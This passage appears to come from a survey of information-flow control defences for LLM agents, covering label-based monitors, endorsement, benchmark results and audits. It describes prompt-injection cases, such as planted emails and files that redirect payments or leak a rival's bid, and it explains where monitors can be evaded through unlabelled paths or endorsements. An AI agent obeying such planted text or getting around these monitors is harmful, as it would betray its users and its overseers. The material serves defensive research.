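
Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers proposed one such condition in *Robust Declassification* (2001). An attacker who can change untrusted data must not learn more than one who only watches. A monitor can enforce this by allowing declassification only if the value and the program-counter label are both trusted. Dov then cannot choose which customer's record the agent releases, which field it releases, or whether it releases anything.

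Without the endorsement, the record in Ana's task is untrusted, so this check stops the agent from telling Dov the account's standing. With the endorsement, the check passes, and security depends on the comparison with the list of contacts. If the code checked only that the customer exists, Dov could name any customer and learn whether that account was in good standing. Robust declassification does not limit how much a program releases. A program that always sends Dov the whole record satisfies it, as long as nothing untrusted influenced the release.

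Ethan Cecchetti, Myers and Owen Arden added a matching condition for endorsement in *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (2017). Under transparent endorsement, a program may endorse data only if the people who influenced the data could also read it. Nonmalleable information flow requires both transparent endorsement and robust declassification.

Suppose Ana's company invites sealed bids, and a rival of Dov's emails an offer of 5,000 euros. Dov's email asks to bid one euro less than the lowest offer on file. A quarantined model that reads both emails writes "4,999". If the agent endorses that number as Dov's bid, he wins by using a figure he was not allowed to see, and the announced price then reveals the rival's offer to him. Transparent endorsement forbids this because Dov influenced the number but could not read it.

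In the four-label lattice, the two conditions together prevent a program from lowering either part of the label (untrusted, secret), because robust declassification requires trusted data and transparent endorsement requires public data. Ana's summary has this label because Dov influenced it and isn't allowed to read it. The agent therefore has to endorse the customer's name while the name is still separate from the record.

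### Endorsing data without releasing secrets

LLMbda, the agent language of Garby and colleagues, has an operation called `endorse` that takes a value and a target label. If i is the integrity part of the target and c is the confidentiality part of the value's own label, the result has the label

pc ⊔ (i, c)

Endorsement ignores the target's confidentiality part, so a program cannot use it to add readers. Endorsing a summary labelled (untrusted, {Ana, Ben}) gives (trusted, {Ana, Ben}), and Dov is still not allowed to read it.

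The join with pc, the program-counter label, prevents untrusted data from controlling an endorsement. If a model writes code after reading Dov's email, LLMbda runs that code with an untrusted pc, and whatever the code endorses stays untrusted. A program could get around this by endorsing the generated code itself, which would then run as trusted. Garby and colleagues describe an optional restriction, based on robustness, that stops endorsed code from producing more code that performs endorsements. The basic rule does not require transparency, so it would allow the trick with the sealed bids.

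Garby and colleagues prove in their "insulated" theorem that termination-insensitive noninterference still holds for the observers used earlier to define secrecy. The integrity part of these observers' labels is untrusted, so only confidentiality limits what they see. Endorsement leaves the confidentiality part of an item's label unchanged, so it doesn't affect which items they can see. If two runs differ only in data that Dov may not read, he sees compatible results, regardless of what he wrote in his email or how often the agent endorsed his words.

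The theorem does not protect integrity. If a plan endorses an account number from Dov's email, he can redirect a payment and every later label check will pass. Each run can also leak one bit by failing to finish. Secrets can lose their protection too if a company's policy connects the secrecy and integrity parts of the label. For example, under the trust rule alone, a secret may leave whenever trusted data led to the call, so endorsing Dov's request for the record would release the record.

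The builder chooses how to split labels into two independent parts, only one of which `endorse` can lower. If that part contains the whole lattice, the theorem guarantees nothing, and if it contains nothing, `endorse` has no effect. Swapping the parts gives a declassification operation that preserves noninterference for integrity. But the theorem provides neither guarantee for a program that uses both operations.

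In Garby and colleagues' test agent, Randori, the model writes the endorsements into its plan before it reads any outside data. On banking tasks without attacks, endorsement raised completion from 62.5% to 75% with one model and from 54.2% to 64.6% with another. These rates come from only 16 tasks, each run three times, and their confidence intervals extend about 20 points either way. No attack succeeded against either model, with or without endorsement. Two attacks succeeded against a third model, GPT-5.2, with endorsement on, but Garby and colleagues report no results for it without endorsement, so it is unclear whether endorsement was responsible.

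### Counting the possible answers

A builder can make an endorsement safer by limiting how much information the untrusted data can pass through it. Suppose trusted code fixes a list of n options, and a quarantined model reads Dov's email and picks one. Whatever the email contains, the answer is one of those n options, so it conveys at most log₂ n bits.

Ten such answers in a row can form n¹⁰ sequences, so they convey at most 10 × log₂ n bits, even if each question depends on the earlier answers.

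| Options per answer | Bits in one answer | Possible sequences of ten answers | Bits in ten answers |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1 | 1,024 | 10 |
| 8 | 3 | 1,073,741,824 | 30 |

Ten eight-way answers can carry thirty bits, enough to specify any nine-digit number. If a plan combined ten such answers into an account number, Dov could choose almost any number. The same bound applies to declassification, where ten such answers about a customer record could reveal a nine-digit tax number.

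A few bits can still cause serious harm. Suppose the agent asks a quarantined model whether an email approves a refund, and pays 900 euros if the answer is yes. Dov needs only one bit to get the money. The bound depends only on the number of alternatives, so a builder should check the consequences of each one as if the attacker had chosen it. In an example from Garby and colleagues, the model sorts an incoming email into one of a few categories, which becomes the subject line of a standard reply, so the worst an attacker can do is put the wrong category there.

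FIDES, the system of Costa and colleagues, enforces the list of options through constrained decoding, which prevents a model from generating any token that does not fit the required format. It also adds the answer's type to the answer's label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no where it would refuse untrusted text. These types form a lattice ordered by how much information they can convey, with yes-or-no answers below longer lists of options and free text at the top.

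However, a join does not track the total amount of information. The join of two yes-or-no types is still yes-or-no, although two such answers together can convey two bits. A builder therefore needs a separate counter to limit the total, and should give any text assembled from several answers the type of free text.

Garby and colleagues object that this exception is hard to audit because it is part of the policy. When the monitor lets a small answer through, the log does not show whether the developer intended that release or the agent leaked something. With an explicit `endorse`, a reviewer can find every exception by searching the program. Garby and colleagues also note that the FIDES evaluation left the exception switched off.

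### Estimating which inputs mattered

Several systems counter label creep by estimating which inputs actually influenced a model's reply and dropping the labels of the rest.

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, measure influence by removing documents. Their program first gets a reply y from the full set of documents C. For a less restricted label L′, it keeps only the documents whose labels may flow to L′, a set written C|L′. It then tests whether

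U(y, C) − U(y, C|L′) ≤ λ

where U measures how well the model predicts the original reply from the given documents and λ is the loss the builder will accept. The program searches downwards for the lowest labels that pass. It then discards y, runs the model again on C|L′ and returns the new reply with the label L′.

For example, a search for the population of New York might return one trusted and one untrusted page. If the trusted page is enough for the model to predict the original answer, the program can regenerate the answer from that page alone and label the new answer trusted.

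In a synthetic test with 14 documents and about 16,000 possible labels per question, the method found exactly the right set of lowest labels 86% of the time. On 20 agent conversations where a better label was possible, it found one in 17 with a small model and 19 with a larger one. Asking the models which documents they had used worked in 9 conversations with the small model and 16 with the larger one. Of 3,465 questions about news articles, the untrusted article was unnecessary for only 647 (about 19%), so even perfect estimates would have left most answers untrusted.

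The second run preserves the guarantee even when the estimate is wrong. The new reply depends on the removed documents only through the choice of L′, and a choice among k labels reveals at most log₂ k bits, or one bit per reply when there are two labels. If the program already knows which label it needs, it can leave the other documents out from the start, so the choice of label leaks nothing. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can add distracting text that prevents the label from improving, which makes the agent less useful but not less secure.

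*GIF* (2026), short for Geometric Information Flow, estimates how much information a language model's output would carry about a small random change to the numbers that represent one passage of text. It uses the model's Jacobian, which gives the rate at which each output number changes with each input number. It then approximates the model as a Gaussian channel, a signal with random noise added, because there is a known formula for the information such a channel carries. In one dimension, a channel with signal-to-noise ratio S carries ½ log₂(1 + S) bits, so a ratio of 3 gives one bit.

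A proof checked in Lean shows that the score is an upper bound on the true local flow, under some smoothness assumptions. The tests covered six open-weight models and three benchmarks, at up to 81 times lower cost than the alternatives. A project page at Columbia University reports near-perfect recall, meaning the method missed very few real flows. But recall does not count false alarms, and the full system adds a small language model to clear some of the flows that GIF flags. The page also reports that scores from small models transfer to models up to 200 times larger. This transfer would help with models whose internals are not available, but the proof does not cover it.

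Local flow measures only the effect of small changes. Suppose a model writes "large account" whenever a balance is above 500 euros, and the balance is 900. Changing the balance slightly would not change the reply, so the local flow is close to zero, yet the reply reveals that the balance is above 500. Noninterference requires comparing 900 with 400 as well as with 901. Dov can also make a large change, by replacing his whole email.

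*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which examines an agent's log after the run. It builds a graph of where data came from, including data the agent saved in earlier sessions. For each sensitive call, it looks for text similar in meaning to something from an untrusted source. If it finds none, it replaces the source with neutral text and tests whether the agent would still have made the call.

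NeuroTaint found 93.5% of the real flows in 400 scenarios that Cai and colleagues constructed, and 92.1% of the flows it reported were real. Its combined score was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for a version of FIDES that lost its labels between sessions, as in Louck's comparison. NeuroTaint runs after the calls, so it can't guarantee what an agent will do. An administrator can use it to investigate an incident, but a monitor that relied on it to remove taint would miss some real flows. A test that removes one source at a time can also fail when two planted pages have the same effect, because removing either one alone doesn't change the result.

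*AgentKernel*, by Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), applies the idea to memory. Suppose a session contains a trusted public preference, a trusted secret email and an untrusted public web page. Giving every memory the join of these labels would make them all untrusted and secret. AgentKernel instead divides the conversation into segments by source, extracts separate memories, and determines which segments support each one. It then searches for the lowest labels that keep each memory valid to within a tolerance λ, as in the method of Siddiqui and colleagues. A memory of the user's preference could then stay trusted and public.

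Zou and colleagues argue that labeling whole sessions is sound but too restrictive to be practical. They accept that an attacker can write text that blurs the boundaries between segments, so that a memory gets too low a label, and they rely on separate limits on what tools can do to contain the damage. The steps they describe assign a label without regenerating the memory from its supporting segments, so a labeling mistake leaves untrusted influence in a memory marked trusted.

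The best argument for all these methods is that without them nearly everything in a long session becomes tainted, and users may switch off a monitor that denies most of their work. But the estimates depend partly on text the attacker writes. Under Siddiqui and colleagues' method, a successful manipulation can affect only the choice of label, because the second run excludes the attacker's text. With the other methods, a low estimate can leave the attacker's influence in the output. A builder can still use such estimates to raise an alarm or to decide which calls a person should review, but they are a weak basis for lowering a label automatically.

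### Letting a model approve a release

FlowSeal, a system by Shim and colleagues, uses a language model to decide whether to declassify text. Ordinary code intercepts every attempt to write or share data and allows it if the text's label may flow to the recipient. If the label may not flow there and the system does not know the recipient, the code sends the protected records and the proposed text to a separate model, which outputs one word, "safe" or "blocked". The model is supposed to block text that reveals, confirms, denies or paraphrases anything in the records.

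Shim and colleagues prove that text derived from a protected record cannot reach an unauthorised recipient unless this checker makes a mistake. With this checker, two messages with the same labels and recipient can get different verdicts because of their wording, which the original lemma about verdicts ruled out.

They argue that the checker's task is much easier than the agent's. The checker answers one yes-or-no question about two inputs and never reads the conversation in which an attacker makes a plausible case. The agent also cannot skip the check. These are real advantages, but the attacker's request still shapes the text the checker receives. The threat model excludes planted instructions, so the tests provide little evidence of how the checker handles text designed to manipulate it.

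The tests used requests that disguise a disclosure as ordinary work. In one, an outsider asks the agent to contribute to a shared page. In another, the outsider asks it to delete the wrong entries from a list, which reveals that the remaining ones are correct. When the agent had elaborate instructions to obtain consent, these attacks extracted 52.2% and 75.6% of the sensitive items. With FlowSeal, they extracted 0.5% and 2.3%. FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, close to the best alternative's 75.9%.

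Replacing the checker with a fixed answer shows how much depends on it:

| Checker | Items leaked through the shared page | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Language model | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Always "blocked" | 1.3% | 0% |
| Always "safe" | 24.9% | 79.4% |

With labels alone, the agent completed nothing in this setup, partly because every recipient was unknown and the data owners ignored all requests for consent. In another test, the owners agreed whenever the agent asked. The agent still shared the authorised records only 32.7% of the time, compared with 61% to 86% with instruction-based defences, apparently because it asked for consent less often.

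Shim and colleagues say that the checker's main weakness is paraphrase, and that an attacker might also split a fact across several messages that look harmless individually. In a small test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, FlowSeal reduced leaks from 34.7% to zero. But the test counted only sensitive facts that appeared word for word, so it could not detect paraphrased leaks, which Shim and colleagues consider the most likely failure.

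### Approval and independent confirmation

A person with the right authority can also make an exception. In the earlier courier example, Ana could phone the company, confirm the account number from the web page and tell the monitor to accept it for that payment. This can work for facts that no program can check. However, Costa and colleagues warn that frequent requests cause confirmation fatigue, in which people approve without reading, and that attackers can manipulate the person who decides.

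The defence therefore depends partly on how the request is worded. If the agent's model writes the request after reading Dov's email, Dov can influence how the release looks to Ana. Ordinary code should instead show her the exact data, its source and its destination. In Hu's tests, models often dropped the warning that a claim was unverified, which is another reason not to rely on a model's summary.

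An approval should also cover no more than the person meant to allow. In Shim and colleagues' formal definition, an owner consents to the release of particular records, but the recipient also joins a trusted group that the agent may always write to. A builder who implemented that group literally would turn permission to share one invoice into permission to share everything with that recipient. The system can avoid this by storing which records and recipient each consent covers.

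Siddiqui and colleagues mention labels that list everyone who must authorise an action, with union as the join. If sending a customer record requires Ben's approval and sending a legal file requires a lawyer's, then sending a summary of the two requires both approvals, so the agent cannot avoid either one by mixing the data.

A trusted source can also make an exception unnecessary by supplying the same information itself. Siddiqui and colleagues give the example of a command that an agent finds on an untrusted website. If an IT administrator later confirms the command in a message, the agent can produce its answer from that message alone, and the answer is trusted under the ordinary rule. The answer is only as reliable as the administrator's check. Forwarding Dov's email under Ben's label would endorse it without any check.

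Requiring confirmation from two trusted parties, as Louck's memory system does, protects against one careless or compromised source only if the two are independent. Two colleagues who copied the courier's account number from the same web page provide no more evidence than the page. If they typed the number into their messages, the messages would carry trusted labels and the monitor would have no record that the number came from the page. The company therefore has to choose parties who can check the fact separately, such as a colleague who holds the courier's signed contract and a bank that can confirm the name on the account.

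## Testing a labelled agent and reading the results

Even if Ana's company chooses its labels, rules and exceptions carefully, the monitor's code may apply them wrongly. An auditor can look for such mistakes before an attacker does, and most of the useful tests don't require a hostile email or a language model.

### Changing the words and keeping the labels

One test checks the lemma that equal labels get equal verdicts. The auditor takes a proposed tool call, replaces the text while keeping the tool, the recipient and every label the same, and runs the monitor again. For Ana's summary, the replacements might include an empty message, a planted command and ten pages of random characters. If a verdict changes, something in the monitor depends on content, and the auditor can show the developer the two calls that got different verdicts.

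A thousand pairs with matching verdicts don't prove noninterference, because the monitor might still make an exception for a phrase that nobody tried. Reading the verdict function's code gives better evidence, but the test is still worth running on the finished system because an error handler or a content filter may come between that function and the tool. FlowSeal can be expected to fail the test because it consults a language model about some messages, so the auditor then has to test that model's judgement separately.

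The test also gives no evidence that the labels are right. A monitor that marks everything trusted and public would pass it perfectly.

### Random inputs and pairs of runs

To check the monotone rule, the auditor lists every operation that produces data, such as joining strings, filling in a template, appending to a file or loading a memory. A test program feeds each operation inputs with random labels and contents and checks that the join of the input labels may flow to the output's label. This test would reveal CaMeL's template flaw, which turned untrusted text into trusted text, on the first untrusted input.

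In a small lattice, the auditor can test every combination of input labels. With four labels, an operation on two inputs has only 4 × 4 = 16 pairs. If the code computes the output's label from the input labels alone, 16 correct results prove that the operation follows the rule. Reader sets have too many combinations to test them all, so the auditor has to sample them or read the code.

A test program can find Fenton's leak by generating short random plans, running each one twice with different secrets, and comparing everything labelled public at the end. Fenton's program fails this test because `z` is public in both runs but has different values. Checking single operations cannot find the leak, because it happens when the program skips an assignment and the monitor has nothing to relabel. If the monitor stops one run, the pair does not count as a failure, because the termination-insensitive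 guarantee permits that difference.

A model that samples its replies can produce different outputs from identical inputs, so the auditor should replace it with a table of prepared replies, one for each conversation. The table can also contain hostile plans that a well-behaved model would rarely write. Every system that reuses CaMeL's code needs the same tests. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their multi-agent version inherits the missed branches because it extends the same interpreter.

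### Looking for ways around the monitor

A monitor with perfect rules is useless for data it never sees, so the auditor also needs a list of every way in and out. Kim and colleagues list the ways in: outside pages and documents, the descriptions and code of third-party tools, the user's own input, and stored memory. For the ways out, Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, pairs each kind of sink with a check that nothing can bypass it. Some of these are:

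| Way out | What the auditor should confirm |
|---|---|
| Files | The monitor blocks or covers direct file functions and helper programs |
| Commands | A raw command taken from untrusted text does not run |
| Network | A second client program needs the same permission as the first |
| Memory | Reading an entry with no label fails |
| Other agents and bots | Text copied to them counts as untrusted when they act on it |

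Microsoft's engineers also count the links an agent displays to its user as a sink, one that is easy to overlook. A link can carry data to an outside host, so they suggest treating links to unapproved hosts as public channels.

The auditor can then compare the log of requests leaving the company's network with the monitor's log. Every request should match a verdict, and a request without one took a path that the monitor missed. The auditor can also add a tool with no labels to see what the system assumes by default. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) warns that a forgotten label defaults to trusted in the deployed form of FIDES, which would make an omission hard to notice.

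These checks cover only the paths that someone listed or a log recorded, and even careful people overlook some. When Santos-Grueiro audited the policy for 24 sinks with 149 fields, the first pass found 18 problems, nine of them high-severity. They included approvals that the policy accepted in ordinary prose, and content that could change what a tool did but wasn't classified that way.

### Reviewing the exceptions

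The last audit task is to count the exceptions. They include every declassification and endorsement in the program, every allowance in the policy and every approval in the log. For each one, the reviewer should ask who can trigger it, how often it can run, and what would happen if an attacker chose the released value.

For an agent like Randori, whose model writes new endorsements into each plan, the reviewer has to sample the plans as well as search the developer's code. How often an exception runs also matters, because one that applies to nearly every task has in effect replaced the rule. If the language makes every exception explicit, a review can establish that the list of exceptions is complete, but whether Dov should learn that an account is in good standing is a business decision.

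### What AgentDojo measures

Unlike these tests of the monitor, benchmarks test the whole agent. Most of the papers on labelled agents use AgentDojo, which simulates an office workspace, a travel agency, a bank and the chat service Slack. Costa and colleagues count 97 user tasks in it, such as paying a bill, and 36 injection tasks, which are goals that an attacker tries to make the agent carry out. Each test case pairs a user task with an injection task from the same environment and plants the attack in data that the agent will read.

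*AgentDojo* (2024) defines three measures:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
- Utility under attack is the share of pairs in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- The targeted attack success rate is the share of pairs in which it carries out the attacker's goal.

An agent that does nothing has an attack success rate of zero, so that rate means little without utility figures. *Render Before Reading* (2026) describes a mild case of this problem. No attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 with its default instructions, but the model often put off financial actions when the request lacked details, so the experimenters told it that it had enough information to act.

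### FIDES in 2025

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, both now outdated. They assumed that the attacker knew the agent's tools. With policies off, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent loop and 21 against FIDES. With policies on, no real injection succeeded against either.

The count of zero "real" attacks comes from a manual review. AgentDojo's automatic scoring still marked three FIDES runs as successful attacks, but Costa and colleagues discounted cases where the monitor had blocked the call, the policy allowed the action, or the attack only changed some text. The zero therefore means that no attack broke the policy, though a planted sentence could have distorted an answer without being counted.

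Policies cost the ordinary loop far more than they cost FIDES, which hides untrusted data from its planner. These are the completion rates with GPT-4o and no attacks:

| Environment | Ordinary loop, policies off | Ordinary loop, policies on | FIDES, policies on |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

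Travel is the exception because its policies let many tools run after the agent has read untrusted data. The ordinary loop lost no tasks there, while GPT-4o had trouble using FIDES's variables. With o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

AgentDojo doesn't supply labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field untrusted if at least one injection task attacked it. This gave them a clear baseline, but it also guaranteed that every planted attack had the right label, which makes the security result less informative than it looks. An administrator labelling a real mailbox has no list of future attacks, and the benchmark cannot show how often they would miss an untrusted source.

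The zero result also does not measure what the policy checks contributed, because a simpler planner that hid all untrusted data and could never open it allowed no real injections either, even with policies off. That planner completed some tasks that should have been impossible without reading the data, partly by guessing and partly because AgentDojo's checks were incomplete, so the utility scores are approximate too.

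### Randori and CaMeL on the banking tasks

Garby and colleagues published results in July 2026 for Randori, their agent written in LLMbda, on AgentDojo's banking tasks only. They also reran CaMeL, with and without its policy checks. There are 16 user tasks, and each agent attempted each one three times. With GPT-5.2 and no attacks, the results were:

| Agent | Runs solved | Rate with 95% interval |
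|---|---:|---:|
| Randori, checks on | 36 of 48 | 75.0% ± 18.9 |
| CaMeL, checks off | 32 of 48 | 66.7% ± 23.4 |
| CaMeL, checks on | 18 of 48 | 37.5% ± 26.6 |

The intervals are wide because the three attempts at each task are not independent. An agent that cannot read a file format, for example, will probably fail all three. Garby and colleagues therefore treat each task as one observation, which leaves a sample of 16. Randori's true rate on similar tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%, and CaMeL's, with its checks on, could be anywhere from 11% to 64%.

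Randori's apparent advantage over the protected CaMeL also comes partly from enforcing only a subset of CaMeL's policies and from plans that may endorse untrusted data.

The attack tests pair each of the 16 user tasks with each of the 9 injection tasks, giving 144 pairs. Three models attempted each pair three times, for a total of 1,296 runs. The attacker succeeded in two runs, both with GPT-5.2 on the same pair. In that pair, the user asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request.

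Garby and colleagues trace both failures to an endorsement of the file's contents, so neither contradicts the noninterference theorem. Without the endorsement, the monitor blocks this attack but also blocks the payment the user wanted. According to Garby and colleagues, one of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's original evaluation was the same case. The other, in the travel tasks, was counted as successful because the agent quoted a hotel review word for word and AgentDojo's scoring looked for those words. TACIT's single failure had the same cause.

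Most of the 1,296 runs did not test the labels. In 97 of the 144 pairs, the attacker needs a tool call or file read that a plan for the user's task would never contain, so writing the plan before reading any data normally stops the attack. Only the other 47 pairs depend on the label checks. No attack on those pairs succeeded with two of the three models. Garby and colleagues estimate that this result is compatible with a true resistance rate as low as 92.4%.

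Planning first can also fail. When a user told CaMeL to follow a file's instructions precisely, the model wrote a plan with a branch for every tool, so the file's author could choose any tool. Two attacks succeeded this way with the policy checks off.

### Fields, effects and events

Santos-Grueiro's system, Context-to-Execution Integrity (CXI), adds finer checks when the agent calls a tool. Suppose a coding agent reads an error log that an attacker can write to. CXI may let the log supply the name of the file to repair, after trusted code has checked the name. This endorsement covers only that field, so the log cannot supply an approval or choose a different tool.

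CXI also checks what the call would do. For a software patch, trusted code approves the exact change to a particular version of the repository, and applying the same patch to another version needs new approval. Finally, the call itself needs permission, because otherwise an attacker's text could trigger a second payment with a legitimate account number and amount.

In 720 AgentDojo runs across six configurations, agents completed 199 tasks safely, and Santos-Grueiro observed no action that bypassed a required permission. In a second test, an agent completed 231 of 400 tasks in software repositories safely, again with no observed bypass. Of the others, 73 failed because the program could not parse the model's output, 61 because the action never received authorisation, and 35 because the agent acted within its permissions but did the task wrong.

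The number of runs overstates the evidence for the gate, because a bypass can happen only when the gate admits an action, and it admitted 204 actions in the AgentDojo configurations with the full checks. A bypass also means an action without the permissions that the policy requires, so the count would miss bad actions that a badly written policy allows. CXI shares this weakness with any system scored by its own rules.

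Santos-Grueiro reports how often models tried something forbidden, which many evaluations omit. In one adversarial test, models chose an unauthorised value in 196 of 300 cases, and explaining the policy in the instructions reduced this to 67. If a model never attempts a forbidden action, the test doesn't show whether the gate would stop one. Zhou and colleagues encountered this problem when every model resisted AgentDojo's chat attacks unaided. CXI's evaluation includes simplified versions of other defences but no direct comparison with FIDES or CaMeL.

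### Outsiders and attackers who adapt

Independent comparisons are scarce, partly because these systems are hard to move between benchmarks. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) leaves CaMeL out of one table because fitting CaMeL's interpreter and policies to the test program would have meant replacing the core of the defence. Researchers who compare their own systems with FIDES have to write its policies themselves. On an outside benchmark, Kravchenko and colleagues report that their system, APPA, completed 69% to 77% of runs without a successful attack in one setting, compared with 36% to 45% for one version of FIDES. They limit this claim to the configurations they tested.

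*A2M* (2026) tests a defence modelled on FIDES against hijacking through third-party tools. With one model, GLM-4.6, three kinds of attack still succeeded in 11.1%, 20.6% and 22.9% of runs. The defence reduced the effect of a fourth attack, which inflates the agent's running costs, from 32.4 to 9.0 times the normal cost. *A2M* distinguishes this configuration from the original FIDES, so the result does not refute Costa and colleagues. When a fixed rule lets an attack through, the cause must be a wrong label, a permissive policy or an unmonitored path, but a builder can't tell which one to fix from the success rate alone.

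*Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced each tool call and drops the labels of the other inputs. It blocked all 34 attack calls in a replay of recorded steps from an attacked agent, under a policy like that of FIDES. Because the steps were recorded, no attacker could respond to the estimates.

Narisetty and colleagues consider this the main gap in the field. Filters and specially trained models also scored well on fixed sets of attacks, but in one study of twelve defences, attackers who knew the defences broke most of them more than 90% of the time. No comparable study covers label-based systems. Narisetty and colleagues ran a small adaptive test on Progent, which uses rules to limit each tool call instead of tracking labels. Progent reduced attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with Progent in mind succeeded 2.6% of the time. The test used a weak model and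 one attack template, and Narisetty and colleagues say stronger attacks remain untested.

An attacker who knows the defence would probably target any part of it that still depends on a model. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that optimises its attacks, points out that Progent uses a second model to update its policy during the run, and that the defence DRIFT uses one to check each action against a plan. If the verdict is computed from labels, the attacker has no such model to manipulate and would have to find an unlabelled source, exploit an endorsement, or do harm with actions the policy allows.

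### Why zero attacks is weaker than a theorem

If each attack succeeds with probability p, then n independent attacks all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. So *Sightline*'s 34 blocked calls are compatible with a success rate of up to about 9%. This bound holds only for attacks like the tested ones.

A theorem such as LLMbda's covers every input and every reply the model could give, including attacks nobody has invented yet. But it applies only to the system it describes, and its assumptions about labels and tools may be false in practice. A benchmark run tests the actual labels, tools and connecting code, so it can reveal a false assumption. A builder needs both kinds of evidence. When reporting benchmark results, the builder should include how many attacks reached the monitor as well as how many it stopped.

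AgentDojo and the theorems both miss some harms. A misleading summary can carry the right label and go to a permitted reader. Neither accounts for what timing reveals. If Ana asks for the wrong customer's record by mistake, her request still counts as a trusted instruction.

An agent can also do permitted work badly. In a separate check of 40 tasks with CXI, every task passed the gate, but only 29 met all their quality requirements without further review. Denials can also cause errors. *Data Leakage Prevention in Agentic Applications via Preemptive Hardening* (2026), which compares another defence with a modified FIDES, warns that an agent under strict rules may make up an answer when it cannot get the data, so an auditor should also read what the agent tells its user after a denial.

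### What is in use and what it costs

Microsoft's engineers describe label tracking in several products, mostly as experiments or prototypes. GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding assistant, has an optional setting that maintains a context label and checks it before certain tool calls. The setting covers selected tools from GitHub's own server and does not yet support other servers.

That server can now attach labels to its results if a developer turns on this feature. It marks content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted. This would have stopped the GitHub attack described at the start. But the labels are coarse, because a private repository may contain text that a contractor copied from a stranger.

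Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, includes a module that hides untrusted results, provides a quarantined model, and either blocks a forbidden call or asks a person about it. Microsoft has also released a gateway that adds labels to tools that lack them. For each tool, a developer has to describe the structure of its results, write a function that propagates labels, and write or choose a policy. The engineers hope to add labels to the MCP standard itself, which would spare each company some of that work. They report no measurements of overhead.

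In research prototypes, label checks seem to add little overhead compared with the extra model queries. According to figures Narisetty and colleagues collected, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an unprotected agent. When the company runs the model itself, CXI takes about 0.16 milliseconds per case to prepare the restrictions on what the model may read for each protected field. CXI can't access the internals of commercial models, so it makes separate queries to read the data and fill in the fields. With those models, a full AgentDojo request took 9.3 to 15.3 seconds. Costa and colleagues had not optimised FIDES for speed, and suggest making it faster by grouping questions to the quarantined model and running several tool calls at once.
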